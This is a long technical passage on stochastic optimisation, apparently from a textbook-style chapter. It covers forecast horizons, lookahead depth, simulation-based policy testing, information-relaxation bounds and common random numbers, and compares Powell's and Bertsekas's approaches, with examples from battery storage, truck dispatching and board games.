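In some problems, a plan can be long enough that nothing after it affects the present decision. Operations researchers call such a planning horizon a *forecast horizon*.

Suppose a battery holds one unit, can fill or empty within an hour, and loses a fifth of the energy it buys, so refilling it takes 1.25 units. The battery is full and the price is 50. If the price falls to 40 or less before it is next at 50 or more, the owner should sell now and refill later for at most 50. If it reaches 50 or more first, the owner should wait and sell then. Once the forecast reaches either event, later prices can't change the decision.

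A battery owner can check whether a plan is long enough by solving it twice, once with the battery ending as empty as possible and once with it ending as full as possible. With prices of 50, 45 and 45, the first plan sells now and the second holds, so the plan is too short. If the next price is 38, both sell now, so it is long enough. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, trace this idea to Bhaskaran and Sethi, who showed for production planning and warehousing that a plan is long enough if two extreme conditions at its end give the same first decisions. They prove that for energy storage, a plan is long enough if and only if the first decisions agree. The test works because, for any other final charge, there is a best plan that stays between the two extremes.

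A forecast horizon doesn't always exist. If the price in the example stays between 40 and 50 forever, the two plans never agree, however long they are. Inefficient batteries are more likely to have this problem, because prices must move further before a trade is profitable.

Prat and colleagues applied the test to Danish prices from late 2024, assuming the storage owner commits to a full day of decisions at a time. Even for storage that takes about half a day to fill, the shortest sufficient plan was often longer than the usual 48 hours, and it reached as much as 410 hours. The order of the prices mattered as much as their size. Rearranging the same prices after the first day changed the required length from 88 hours to between 36 and 91, depending on the order.

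But a plan can fail the test and still work well. With 48-hour plans, fast storage lost 0.1% of its profit, slow storage 10%, and slow storage that leaked energy 49%. With five-day plans, none lost more than 0.2%. Prat and colleagues assumed exact forecasts, so their results show how far ahead prices matter. The Estonian study shows how much of that information is still useful when forecasts contain errors.

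### Looking ahead during learning

A program can also plan ahead while it learns its value estimate, as AlphaGo Zero does. Efroni and colleagues studied this in 2018 for policy iteration, in which each round evaluates the current policy and then improves it. The usual improvement looks one step ahead and shrinks the upper bound on the remaining loss by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. Protopapas and Barakat explain in *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) that looking $h$ steps ahead changes this factor to $\gamma^h$. For $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the bound tenfold takes 22 rounds when looking one step ahead and 5 rounds when looking five steps ahead.

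Planning further ahead makes each round take more work. If the program updates a table of all states, the planning work grows only in proportion to $h$, so the five rounds need 25 planning sweeps instead of 22, but only 5 valuations instead of 22. If the program searches a tree, the work can grow exponentially with $h$. Protopapas and Barakat extended the method to policies that change gradually, and in tests on a small exploration problem, the faster progress far outweighed the extra computing time.

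Fitted estimates make lookahead more important. Winnicki and colleagues show that learning with a linear formula can diverge unless the number of planned steps plus the number of rollout steps is large enough. In the earlier two-state example, with estimates of $\theta$ and $2\theta$ and a discount factor of 0.99, fitting both states to targets that follow the process for $k$ steps before using the estimate multiplies $\theta$ by $1.2\times0.99^k$. With one step, $\theta$ grows by 19%. From 19 steps on, it shrinks towards the correct value of 0. The planned and simulated steps have to shrink errors by more than the fit magnifies them. The number of steps that Winnicki and colleagues prove sufficient depends on the features and grows at most with the logarithm of the number of states.

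### A different depth for each state

In the selling problem, how many offers ahead the seller needs to plan depends on the current offer. The seller can accept 100 without planning, but needs to consider one future offer to reject 20, two to reject 60 and all three to reject 70. A planner who always looks the same number of steps ahead either wastes computation on the easy decisions or gets the hard ones wrong.

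A model's accuracy can vary between states. A robot may predict its movements well on open ground and badly near obstacles. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable. It learns this accumulated error with the same kind of step-by-step updates that other programs use to learn values. The method learned good policies from less experience than fixed-horizon planners and model-free methods.

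This flexibility requires another estimate, which can be wrong. A battery owner can avoid this estimate by running the test with the two extreme plans at each decision and lengthening the plan only while the two lead to different choices.

### Choosing the horizon

In practice, a planner can set $H$ by trial:

1. **Find the longest plan that fits the deadline.** This is the upper limit on $H$.
2. **Raise $H$ until the first decision stops changing.** Do this for many states that come up in simulated operation. A decision that stays the same for a few steps may still change later. Suppose the price is 30 now, 35 for the next ten hours and 80 after that, and the battery loses a fifth of what it buys. Plans of up to eleven hours buy nothing now, but a twelve-hour plan does. The trial should therefore cover at least one full cycle of prices or demand. If plans with very low and very high terminal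 values agree, it can stop sooner.
3. **Raise $H$ until the simulated reward stops rising.** Run the whole policy in the base model, with forecast errors as large as the real ones and the same random events for every $H$.
4. **Choose the shortest horizon that does about as well as the best.** In one of the Estonian cases, the best horizon was 15 hours, but 9 or 10 earned almost as much.
5. **Repeat the trial when the terminal value or the model changes.** A better terminal value usually makes a shorter plan sufficient, while a better model makes a longer one worthwhile.

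If the second and third steps suggest different plan lengths, the choice should be based on reward. When the first decision stops changing as the plan gets longer, this shows only that the planner has solved the lookahead model, which may be wrong. The earlier controller that misjudged the effect of its corrections performed best with a two-step plan, although its decisions stopped changing only with longer plans.

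A planner with recorded data but no simulator can use cross-validation, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues did. They split the data into three parts, fitted a model to two of them, used it to compute a policy for each discount factor, and tested each policy in a model fitted to the third part. After rotating the parts, they kept the discount factor with the best average. This method did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data. With very little data, though, the test model is less random than the real world, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

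## Testing a policy and finding out why it fails

Trying out planning horizons in a simulator is one use of a test that works for any policy. The simulation starts in the first state, uses the policy to make a decision, draws the new information, updates the state, and continues to the last period. One such run follows one *sample path*, and its total reward depends heavily on luck. The owner therefore averages over $N$ paths:

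$$\bar F^{\pi}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}C\big(S^n_t,X^{\pi}(S^n_t)\big)$$

The page *Policies* on Powell's website gives historical records and a mathematical model as two sources for the new information. Recorded prices are realistic, but they suit only decisions that don't affect prices. If a battery is so large that its evening sales push the price down, a simulation with recorded prices overstates what it earns. The owner can also test a policy in the field, but a week of results takes a week to collect, and mistakes cost money.

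### Why the planner's own figures are not enough

A direct lookahead gives a predicted total with every plan, and often a proof that no better plan exists, but neither measures how good the policy is. In the earlier example of the building with a wind farm, the plan based on the forecast is to buy nothing, at a predicted cost of 0. No plan can cost less than 0, so the solution is optimal and the bound is exact. But the bound holds only if the forecast is always right, and in the base model this policy costs 200 on average.

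Powell observed in 2014 that researchers had done a lot of work on how well they solved lookahead models and very little on how the resulting policies performed in the base model. SDDP is an exception. Its cuts give a decision in every state and period, so the bound applies to the policy if the owner treats the whole problem that SDDP solves as the base model. Even then, the bound covers only the small set of inflows that the program uses for each month.

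### A floor and a ceiling

An average reward of 70 is hard to judge until the owner knows what a poor policy and a perfect one would earn. The myopic policy sets a minimum to beat. A tuned buy-low, sell-high rule usually earns more, and a complicated policy that can't beat that rule isn't worth its computing time.

The floor also helps in interpreting percentages of the optimum. *Least squares policy iteration with instrumental variables vs. direct policy search* (Moazeni, Scott and Powell, 2019) tested policies for a battery that helps a wind farm meet demand. Even the myopic policy earned money from the wind. Suppose such a policy earns 60 and the best possible policy earns 100. A policy that earns 70 then reaches 70% of the optimum but only a quarter of the possible gain over the myopic policy.

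To find a ceiling on performance, the owner can shrink the problem until it can be solved exactly. Moazeni and colleagues reduced most of their problems to 33 charge levels, 20 prices and 10 wind levels, and held demand and the time of day fixed. Each exact solution still took about two weeks to compute. They ran every method 100 times because a fitted value estimate depends on the random data used to train it.

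A policy that does well on the reduced problem may still do badly at full size. But the reduced problem is the best place to look for faults, because the owner knows the right decision in every state.

### The perfect-information bound and how to tighten it

At full size, the owner can calculate a ceiling on average earnings by finding the best plan for each path as if it were known in advance, then averaging the results. For the seller with three offers to come, the ceiling is 78.125, while the best policy without advance knowledge earns 73.75. A seller who holds out for 100 until the last offer earns 71.875, which is 6.25 below the ceiling but only 1.875 below the best policy.

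In 2010, Brown, Smith and Peng Sun introduced a remedy called *information relaxation*. The owner still lets the imaginary decision maker see the future, but penalizes it for using that knowledge. The penalties must average zero for any decision maker who can't see ahead.

In the selling problem, call the three offers $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. The first charge is $X_3-50$, and the seller pays it on refusing the second offer. A real seller doesn't know $X_3$ at that point, so the charge averages zero. A seller with foresight now gets exactly 50 from the last offer, whatever it is, and so earns the best of $X_1$, $X_2$ and 50:

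$$\tfrac7{16}\cdot100+\tfrac5{16}\cdot60+\tfrac4{16}\cdot50=75$$

If the seller refuses the first offer, they pay the second charge, $\max(X_2,50)-65$. Refusing is then worth exactly 65, and the average of $\max(X_1,65)$ is 73.75, the true value.

These charges use the exact values, which aren't available in harder problems. An estimate can be used instead, as long as the charge subtracts the estimate's own average. If the seller uses 35 instead of 50 in the second charge, it becomes $\max(X_2,35)-57.5$. The bound is then 74.06, which is only 0.31 too high, although the estimate is 15 too low.

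In general, without discounting, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(C(S_t,x_t)-\bar V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})+\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\,\big|\,S_t,x_t\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The bound holds for any estimate $\bar V$, though a poor estimate makes it looser. The penalties don't change the average reward of a policy that can't see the future. A planner who can see the future could copy that policy's decisions on every path, so the planner's best average reward is at least as high.

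The charges matter most when uncertainty is high. Brown and Smith computed bounds for a shop that orders stock over five periods. With highly variable demand, the lowest possible average cost was 607. Perfect information without charges gave a bound of 248, or 41% of that cost. A charge that cancelled only the benefit of knowing the current period's demand raised the bound to 600, or 99%. When demand varied much less, the bound without charges was already 84% of the lowest possible cost.

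The owner can also reveal less of the future. In a second version of the problem, ordering costs and average demand changed over time. Revealing everything gave a bound equal to 46.5% of the optimal cost. Revealing the costs and average demands, but not the actual demand in each period, gave a bound of 98.6% without any charges.

Comparing a policy's decisions with those of a solution that has foresight can show where the policy goes wrong. In another inventory problem, the solution with foresight ordered less just before demand fell, while the myopic policy kept ordering too much. Brown, Smith and Sun then improved the myopic policy's estimate of leftover stock by allowing for a fall in demand.

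### The same random paths for every policy

Suppose an owner simulates two policies on 100 paths each, and each policy's reward has a standard deviation of 50. If the two sets of paths are separate, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50^2}{100}+\frac{50^2}{100}}\approx7.1$$

If both policies face the same paths, the owner can subtract one reward from the other on each path. A day of high prices helps both policies, so its effect largely cancels out. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error over 100 paths is $10/\sqrt{100}=1$. A true advantage of 3 is then three standard errors, which is easy to detect. With separate paths, the same advantage is less than half a standard error, and the owner would need 5,000 paths per policy to reach the same precision.

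Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain it with the formula

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two rewards. Sharing paths helps when the covariance is positive. In the example, the correlation is 0.98.

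Correlations this high do occur. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Most correlations between the paired outcomes were above 0.9. In one comparison, treating the runs as independent made the confidence interval for the effect on output per person ten times as wide.

Sharing can also make the comparison less precise. If one policy keeps the battery full and the other keeps it empty, a price jump helps the first and hurts the second. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard error in the example would rise from 7.1 to 8.7. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979) reports an inventory model in which this happened. The owner can detect the problem by calculating the standard error directly from the differences.

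Two simulations that start from the same random seed can still produce different prices. If one policy triggers an extra random draw, such as a check for a battery fault, every later price comes from a different random number. The owner can avoid this by generating all the prices beforehand or by using a separate random stream for each uncertain quantity. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reported that, in a simulation of births and maternal deaths, matching the random numbers event by event gave higher correlations than sharing a seed.

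### From symptoms to causes

When a policy performs well below the ceiling, the owner can replace one simplified part at a time and rerun the policy on the same paths. Four common symptoms can help the owner choose which part to replace first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan ends with the stock used up | No terminal value | Solve with the lowest and highest possible final stock, and see whether the first decision changes |
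| Reward rises steeply as the plan gets longer | Weak value estimate | Replace the estimate with simulated values from a decent policy, and see whether short plans catch up |
| Reward falls as the plan gets longer | Wrong lookahead model | Plan with the simulator's own future, and see whether the fall disappears |
| The value estimate fits well but decisions are poor | Errors in ranking | Simulate the leading decisions from a sample of states, and compare their order with the estimate's |

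Running down the stock at the end of a plan does harm only when it changes the first decision, but the loss can then be severe. Prat and colleagues found that planning over much too short a period could make some types of storage lose money. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) describes a fix for a value function computed over a fixed period. The battery's owner first solves the problem with leftover energy valued at zero, then solves it again using the resulting start-of-period values as the terminal values, and repeats this until the decisions stop changing. The values may keep growing, because each round adds another period's earnings, but adding the same amount to every state doesn't change any decision.

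**Reward that rises with depth.** A steep rise in reward as plans get longer can mean that the value estimate is poor. In the control problem with $x'=x+u$, planning a second step cuts the cost from 5.81 to 1.65 when the terminal coefficient is 0.1, but by only about 3% when it is 1. The rise can also come from a good forecast that the value estimate doesn't include. To check, the owner can replace each day's forecast with the usual prices for that time of day. If longer plans then add little reward, the rise came from the forecast information missing from the estimate.

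*Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a Pokémon program that has to guess the opponent's choices, hidden properties and random events for every turn it looks ahead. Because these guesses build on one another, its developers had to find the depth beyond which looking further made play worse.

The value estimate can also be at fault. A wider or deeper search considers more options, so it is more likely to find one that the estimate overrates. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that expanding the search can make language models perform worse when the model that scores the answers is poorly matched to the one that writes them. If reward still falls when the planner uses the simulator instead of its own model of the environment, the estimate is probably at fault. *Learning to Play* describes lookahead pathology, in which deeper search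 leads to worse decisions, as uncommon in practice, so it makes sense to check the planner's model first.

Powell's quadratic formula seemed to match the true value function of a storage problem well, but the policy based on it reached only about 70% of the optimum. The same formula reached about 95% when its weights were tuned for reward instead of fit. The formula could therefore produce good decisions, and the problem was how its weights had been fitted. If tuning had not helped, the features would have been the more likely cause.

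### The cost of tuning a slow policy

Tuning multiplies the computing time of a test by the number of settings tried. With the planner that takes 2 seconds per decision, testing 50 settings on 100 simulated days of hourly decisions takes about 67 hours.

Shared paths let the owner drop bad settings early. The owner could run all 50 settings on 20 days, keep the best ten, and run only those on the other 80 days. This takes 24 hours instead of 67. If the daily difference between two settings has a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of its mean after 20 days is 2.2, so a setting worse by 10 will almost certainly drop out, but one worse by 1 may survive.

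The owner can also choose each setting based on earlier results. Moazeni and colleagues tuned only two or three weights, allowing 50 simulated policies per problem. They used a rule called the *knowledge gradient*, which picks the setting whose trial is expected to most improve the best estimated result. A grid of five values per weight would need 125 trials for three weights and almost ten million for ten.

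The winning setting's score is usually too high, because luck helped it win. If 50 settings are equally good and their averages have independent errors with a standard error of 1, the best one will look about 2.2 better than it is. The owner should test the winner again on new paths. Testing the slow planner on another 100 days takes 80 minutes.

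## Which method suits which problem

A test in the base model can rank any set of policies on one problem, but Powell thinks it unlikely that anyone would try all four classes of policy to see which is best. He names one notable exception, a study he did with Stephan Meisel of the University of Münster.

### Five versions of one storage problem

In *Tutorial on Stochastic Optimization in Energy*, Powell and Meisel (2016) ran five policies on five versions of a problem in which a battery stores energy from a wind farm and the grid to help meet demand for power. The table follows the description by Powell (2018) in *A Unified Modeling and Algorithmic Framework for Optimization under Uncertainty*.

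| Conditions | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Very random prices with extreme spikes, no daily pattern | Buy below one price, sell above another |
| Random prices and wind without extreme spikes, no daily pattern | A plan with tuned upper and lower limits on every period after the first |
| Moderately random prices and wind, demand that varies over time, poor wind forecasts | A concave, piecewise-linear value estimate for each period |
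| Little randomness, accurate forecasts | A plan that treats the forecasts as certain |
| Random prices and wind, conditions that change over time, noisy forecasts | The same plan with a tuned parameter that makes it more robust |

Three of the five winning policies compute a plan over several periods at every decision, and only one uses a value function. But Powell and Meisel designed the versions of the problem to bring out the strengths of each class. The results therefore show that no class is always best, without showing how often each would win on real problems.

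Each policy's score is its earnings as a percentage of what an owner with perfect foresight would have earned. No real policy can be expected to reach 100% when prices are random, and in the selling problem the best possible policy reaches only 94%. A low score can therefore mean that the future was hard to predict, so only the differences between policies on the same version of a problem are informative.

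### Why price spikes favour a simple rule

Random prices alone don't make a forecast-based plan bad. Suppose a battery holds one unit, fills or empties within an hour and loses nothing, and each hour's price $p$ is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $D$ be how much more the owner can expect to earn in the long run with a full battery than with an empty one. With a full battery, the owner can sell for $p$ or keep a unit worth $D$. With an empty one, the owner can do nothing or pay $p$ for a unit worth $D$. Therefore

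$$D=\mathbb{E}[\max(p,D)]-\mathbb{E}[\max(0,D-p)]=\mathbb{E}[p]$$

because $\max(p,D)$ is always equal to $p+\max(0,D-p)$. A stored unit is worth exactly the average price, however extreme the spikes are. An owner who plans with the average as a certain forecast buys below it and sells above it, which is optimal.

Now suppose the store loses half the energy it buys, so storing one unit costs $2p$. The price is 20 with probability one half, 60 with probability two fifths and 250 with probability one tenth. Replacing $D-p$ with $D-2p$ in the formula gives $D=75$, so the owner should keep the unit when the price is 60 and wait for 250. Buying at 20 and selling only at 250 earns 17.5 an hour on average. An owner who plans with the average price, 59, as the forecast sells at 60 and earns 14.5 an hour.

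An owner could find the better rule by trying a few pairs of buying and selling prices in a simulator, without any forecast or model of the spikes. A single pair works because conditions are the same at every hour. If conditions followed a daily pattern, the owner would need to tune as many as 24 pairs, which is much harder. A value estimate handles this more easily, because each simulated day provides an observation for every hour.

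### How accurate the forecasts have to be

Forecast accuracy can also change which policy performs better. Suppose the price is 60 every night, and the next evening's price is 40 or 120 with equal probability. A storage owner with a fitted value for each hour knows that a unit stored at night is worth 80 on average, so buys every night and earns an average of 20 a day.

Another owner has a forecast of the evening price that is right with probability $q$ and treats it as certain. This owner buys only when the forecast is 120, gaining 60 if it is right and losing 20 if it is wrong. The average is

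$$\tfrac12\big(60q-20(1-q)\big)=40q-10$$

A third owner moves the forecast towards the average of 80 before planning, and moves it further when the forecast is less reliable. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, a forecast of 120 becomes 88 and one of 40 becomes 72. Both are above 60, so this owner buys every night.

| Forecast right | Stored value | Plan trusting the forecast | Plan with adjusted forecast |
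|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 30 |

This matches the pattern in Powell and Meisel's last three versions. The stored values do better than the plan when forecasts are poor, but worse when they are accurate. The adjusted plan does at least as well as both throughout, provided the owner has tuned the adjustment to the forecast's real accuracy.

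The owner with stored values could do just as well by adding the forecast to the state, but this is easy only because the forecast has two possible values. *A unified framework for stochastic optimization* (Powell, 2018) describes problems that involve forecasts as a broad class in which accurate value estimates are infeasible.

### Storage problems with known optima

Powell's group at Princeton also tested many methods on storage problems small enough to solve exactly. The table combines results that Powell summarised in 2014 with those of Jiang and colleagues.

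| Method | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear value estimate kept concave | 98–99% |
| Plan that treats the forecast as certain | 95–99% |
| Quadratic formula, weights tuned in a simulator | about 95% |
| Value estimate from support vector regression, a general-purpose fitting method | 80–90% |
| Quadratic formula fitted to values | about 70% |

Jiang and colleagues compared four general-purpose fitting methods on 17 problems. Support vector regression did best, and the other three often fell well below 90% of the optimal value. The researchers did not find even 90% encouraging, because the problems were much simpler than most real ones. The simulations took a lot of computation, so each method used only about an eighth of the states and ran for ten rounds of policy improvement. A method that stored values in a table and used their monotonicity completed five million passes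 in two days and did about as well as support vector regression.

These results support using structure when it exists, but the percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the group tested the quadratic formulas on problems whose conditions never changed and the concave estimates on problems with daily patterns. The concave method also included a backward pass designed for this storage application, and the comparison did not include deep neural networks.

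The choice of problems may also have hidden some differences between planning and value estimates. Exact solutions need a small state, so the problems of Jiang and colleagues have no forecasts that change from hour to hour. This removes a planner's main advantage, the ability to use the latest forecast. But storage in these problems has no losses, which helps a planner that relies on averages, although the argument that a unit is worth exactly the average price doesn't fully apply because the storage takes six periods to fill.

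The concave method works well with hundreds or thousands of storage devices, but it can handle only one or two variables for outside conditions such as weather and prices. Jiang and colleagues concluded that none of the methods would scale reliably to more complex problems.

### When better forecasts don't earn more

When direct lookahead depends on good forecasts, comparing forecasts by the profit a battery makes with them can mislead its owner, as Hirsch and Ziel (2026) show in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*.

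In the day-ahead market, traders bid today for each hour of tomorrow. In one popular strategy, the trader picks the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts, then sets a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the forecast distribution. In the simplest version, either both orders go through or neither does.

Suppose the buying price is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40, and the selling price anywhere from 60 to 80. An accurate forecaster who sets the buying limit at the 70th percentile and the selling limit at the 30th offers to buy at up to 34 and sell at 66 or more. Both orders go through 49% of the time, with an average gain of 46, so the expected profit is about 22.5. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.5 and uses the same percentiles sets the limits at 40 and 60. The trade then always goes through and earns 40 on average. The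 exaggerated forecast leads to a higher profit because the limits from the accurate forecast reject profitable trades.

Hirsch and Ziel then replaced the strategy with a stochastic plan that uses the joint distribution of all 24 prices. Even then, different forecasts can earn the same profit. If the true average prices are 30 at night and 70 in the evening, a forecast of 20 and 80 leads to the same trade as one of 45 and 55. If a battery has no losses and its owner cares about average profit, only the order of the prices matters. Hirsch and Ziel therefore also evaluated forecasts with a measure based on Kendall's tau, a statistic based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order.

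A forecast of average prices is enough when an owner must commit to the whole day in advance. The profit from a fixed schedule is a sum of prices times quantities, so the average profit depends only on the average prices. If the owner can decide again each hour, the spread of possible prices also matters, because the owner can wait for a good one.

### Five questions, in order

These results suggest that, for a new problem, questions that can rule out a method should come before those that only make it more or less attractive.

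Direct lookahead needs a usable model of the system. Powell's examples of systems that are hard to model include climate, production plants and human behaviour. A decision maker who has only records of what happened can learn a decision rule, estimate a value for each pair of state and decision, or fit a model to the records. A simulator is enough for tree search and rollout, and a formula for the effect of a decision is enough for post-decision values.

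**Is the decision one choice from a short list, or many quantities under changing constraints?** According to Powell, Monte Carlo tree search is limited to problems with a few dozen options per state. Ten trucks can be assigned to ten loads in more than 3.6 million ways. Linear programming can handle decisions of this size, either by planning several steps ahead or by using a value estimate whose shape suits a linear program. It also adapts when the constraints change. If a driver is ill, the dispatcher removes that driver from the program and solves it again, while a trained network might still assign the driver a load.

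Estimating the value of a state is easier when the value function has a known structure, and the most useful structure is diminishing returns, as with storage. Size matters less than it seems. Powell has used value estimates on transport problems with more than 10,000 state dimensions. These estimates add up a separate value for each resource, and a decision needs only the value of one more unit. This works less well when resources affect each other's value, because such interactions are hard to fit with a formula. Planning several steps ahead captures them by following the resources through the next few steps.

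When good forecasts change from day to day, a plan can use them without refitting anything. The forecasts need to be accurate enough to improve decisions. If they are useful but noisy, the owner should try a tuned adjustment before a scenario tree.

The number of decisions and the time available for each often change how the work is divided between training and planning, without changing the type of method. A tight deadline can rule out a long plan, while a large number of decisions can justify a long training run, as the break-even calculation showed.

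### A battery, a truck fleet and a board game

| | Battery with accurate forecasts | Large truck fleet | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Charge known exactly, prices forecast | Movements known, future loads simulated | Exact rules |
| Decision | A few flows of energy | Thousands of linked assignments | One move, about 30 options in chess |
| Structure | Diminishing returns to stored energy | Diminishing returns to trucks in one place | No simple shape |
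| Changing forecasts | Central | Useful, but each truck soon gets a new load | None |
| Decisions and time | One an hour, minutes to compute | Many a day, little time for each | Millions in training, seconds in play |
| Starting point | Plan with a terminal value | Value estimate inside an assignment problem | Learned value with tree search |

For the battery, a linear program over the next day or two solves in well under the hour available and can use each new forecast immediately. The owner can add concave terminal values, fitted from past prices, so that the plan doesn't empty the battery at the end. If forecasts are less accurate than expected, the owner can tune an adjustment to the forecasts. If prices were stable and forecasts poor, the owner would do better to use the fitted values alone.

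Suppose two trucks are at a depot, and any number of loads are available to cities A and B. Each load to A pays 400, and each load to B pays 600. Tomorrow, the first truck in A will be worth 720, because a load worth 900 will probably be waiting there, and the second will be worth only 270. In B, the first truck will be worth 200 and the second 100.

A myopic dispatcher sends both trucks to B and earns $1{,}200+300=1{,}500$. Sending both to A gives $800+990=1{,}790$, and sending one to each gives $1{,}000+920=1{,}920$, which is best. A dispatcher who values every truck in A at 720 expects 2,240 from sending both there, so sends both. To lead to the right decision, the estimate has to include the diminishing returns from additional trucks.

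An assignment program handles these declining values easily, and its dual solution shows what one more truck in each place would have been worth. Solving the program once therefore updates the estimates for every location. Powell uses the same method for a blood bank that holds eight blood types at several ages, where one linear program gives a new observation for each combination of type and age.

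Powell describes value estimates as very successful in such fleet problems and attributes this to the convexity of the value functions. Searching a full tree is infeasible, but a short plan can help where the estimate is weak. If cities A and B are close together, a truck in one can serve the other, so a truck in A is worth less when B already has one. Separate estimates for the two cities miss this effect, but a one-day plan with trucks moving between them would include it.

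Some preferences are hard to express as money. A dispatcher may want to give long loads to pairs of drivers who share a truck, without making this a strict rule. Powell suggests adding to the optimisation a penalty for departing from this preference, and tuning the size of the penalty in the simulator. This combines a value estimate with a simple rule.

In a board game, each position offers a short list of moves and the rules determine exactly what each move leads to, so tree search is possible. The values of positions have no known structure, such as concavity, that would make them easier to fit, but a program can learn them from the results of millions of games against itself. Powell (2019), in *ORF 544 Week 6 Modeling The unified framework 1*, describes AlphaGo as a hybrid of tree search, a policy function and a value function.

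### Where Powell and Bertsekas disagree

Powell and Bertsekas seem to give opposite advice. Powell writes that value estimates work best only when one can exploit the structure of the problem. When they aren't accurate enough, he turns to direct lookahead, which he calls "a brute force approach." Bertsekas expects most of the quality of the decisions to come from looking ahead during operation, even with a rough value estimate.

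Part of the conflict comes from terminology, because what Bertsekas calls one-step lookahead is a value-based policy in Powell's classification. Bertsekas's result that one-step lookahead greatly improves a rough estimate therefore partly supports value-based policies. Bertsekas and Powell also both recommend planning several steps ahead and then estimating the value of the last state reached.

Powell and Bertsekas also rank the methods by different standards. Powell's "when all else fails" reflects how much work a lookahead takes, since a stochastic plan can be hard to solve and slow to simulate. It doesn't imply poor results, as simple plans reached 95–99% of the optimum in the storage tests. Bertsekas ranks methods by how much they improve the policy.

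Powell often prefers tuned rules and tuned one-period optimisations to either kind of lookahead. Powell believes that these policies solve the vast majority of real problems and that researchers pay them too little attention. One reason for this preference is that these policies are tuned in a realistic simulator, while a lookahead has to simplify the future. Powell also acknowledges that someone has to choose their form and that tuning them is hard.

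The storage tests are a problem for Bertsekas's view of how rough a value estimate can be. The policy with the fitted quadratic formula already used one-step lookahead, yet it earned only about 70% of the optimum. The Newton-step argument implies rapid improvement only when the estimate is reasonably close to the true value, and its clearest examples are systems in which a small error changes the decision slightly. In storage, a small error in the value of a stored unit may make a battery owner facing a fixed price switch from buying at full speed to selling at full speed.

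Games are a problem for Powell's view because the backgammon and chess networks learned useful values without concavity or any other shape that their developers could impose. The developers had an exact simulator and could produce as much training data as their computers allowed. A known structure may matter most when data are scarce, because it lets one observation correct many estimates at once. This would explain both sets of results, though no experiment described here varied the structure and the amount of data separately.

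Bertsekas would probably respond to the 70% result by planning more steps or using rollout. Powell's storage results don't include a policy that plans several steps and then uses the fitted quadratic formula. Testing this policy on the same problems with one, two, five and ten steps would show how quickly planning makes up for a poor estimate. Adding forecasts that change every hour would make the test more realistic, but it would then need an upper bound in place of the exact optimum.

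An owner can combine the two approaches by tuning a simple rule, as Powell suggests, and then using it as the base policy for rollout. For example, the rule of buying every night earns 20 a day. Rollout compares buying with not buying each night, and if the forecast is right 90% of the time, it buys only when the forecast is 120, which earns 26 a day. The owner can then decide whether the extra 6 a day justifies running simulations for every decision.
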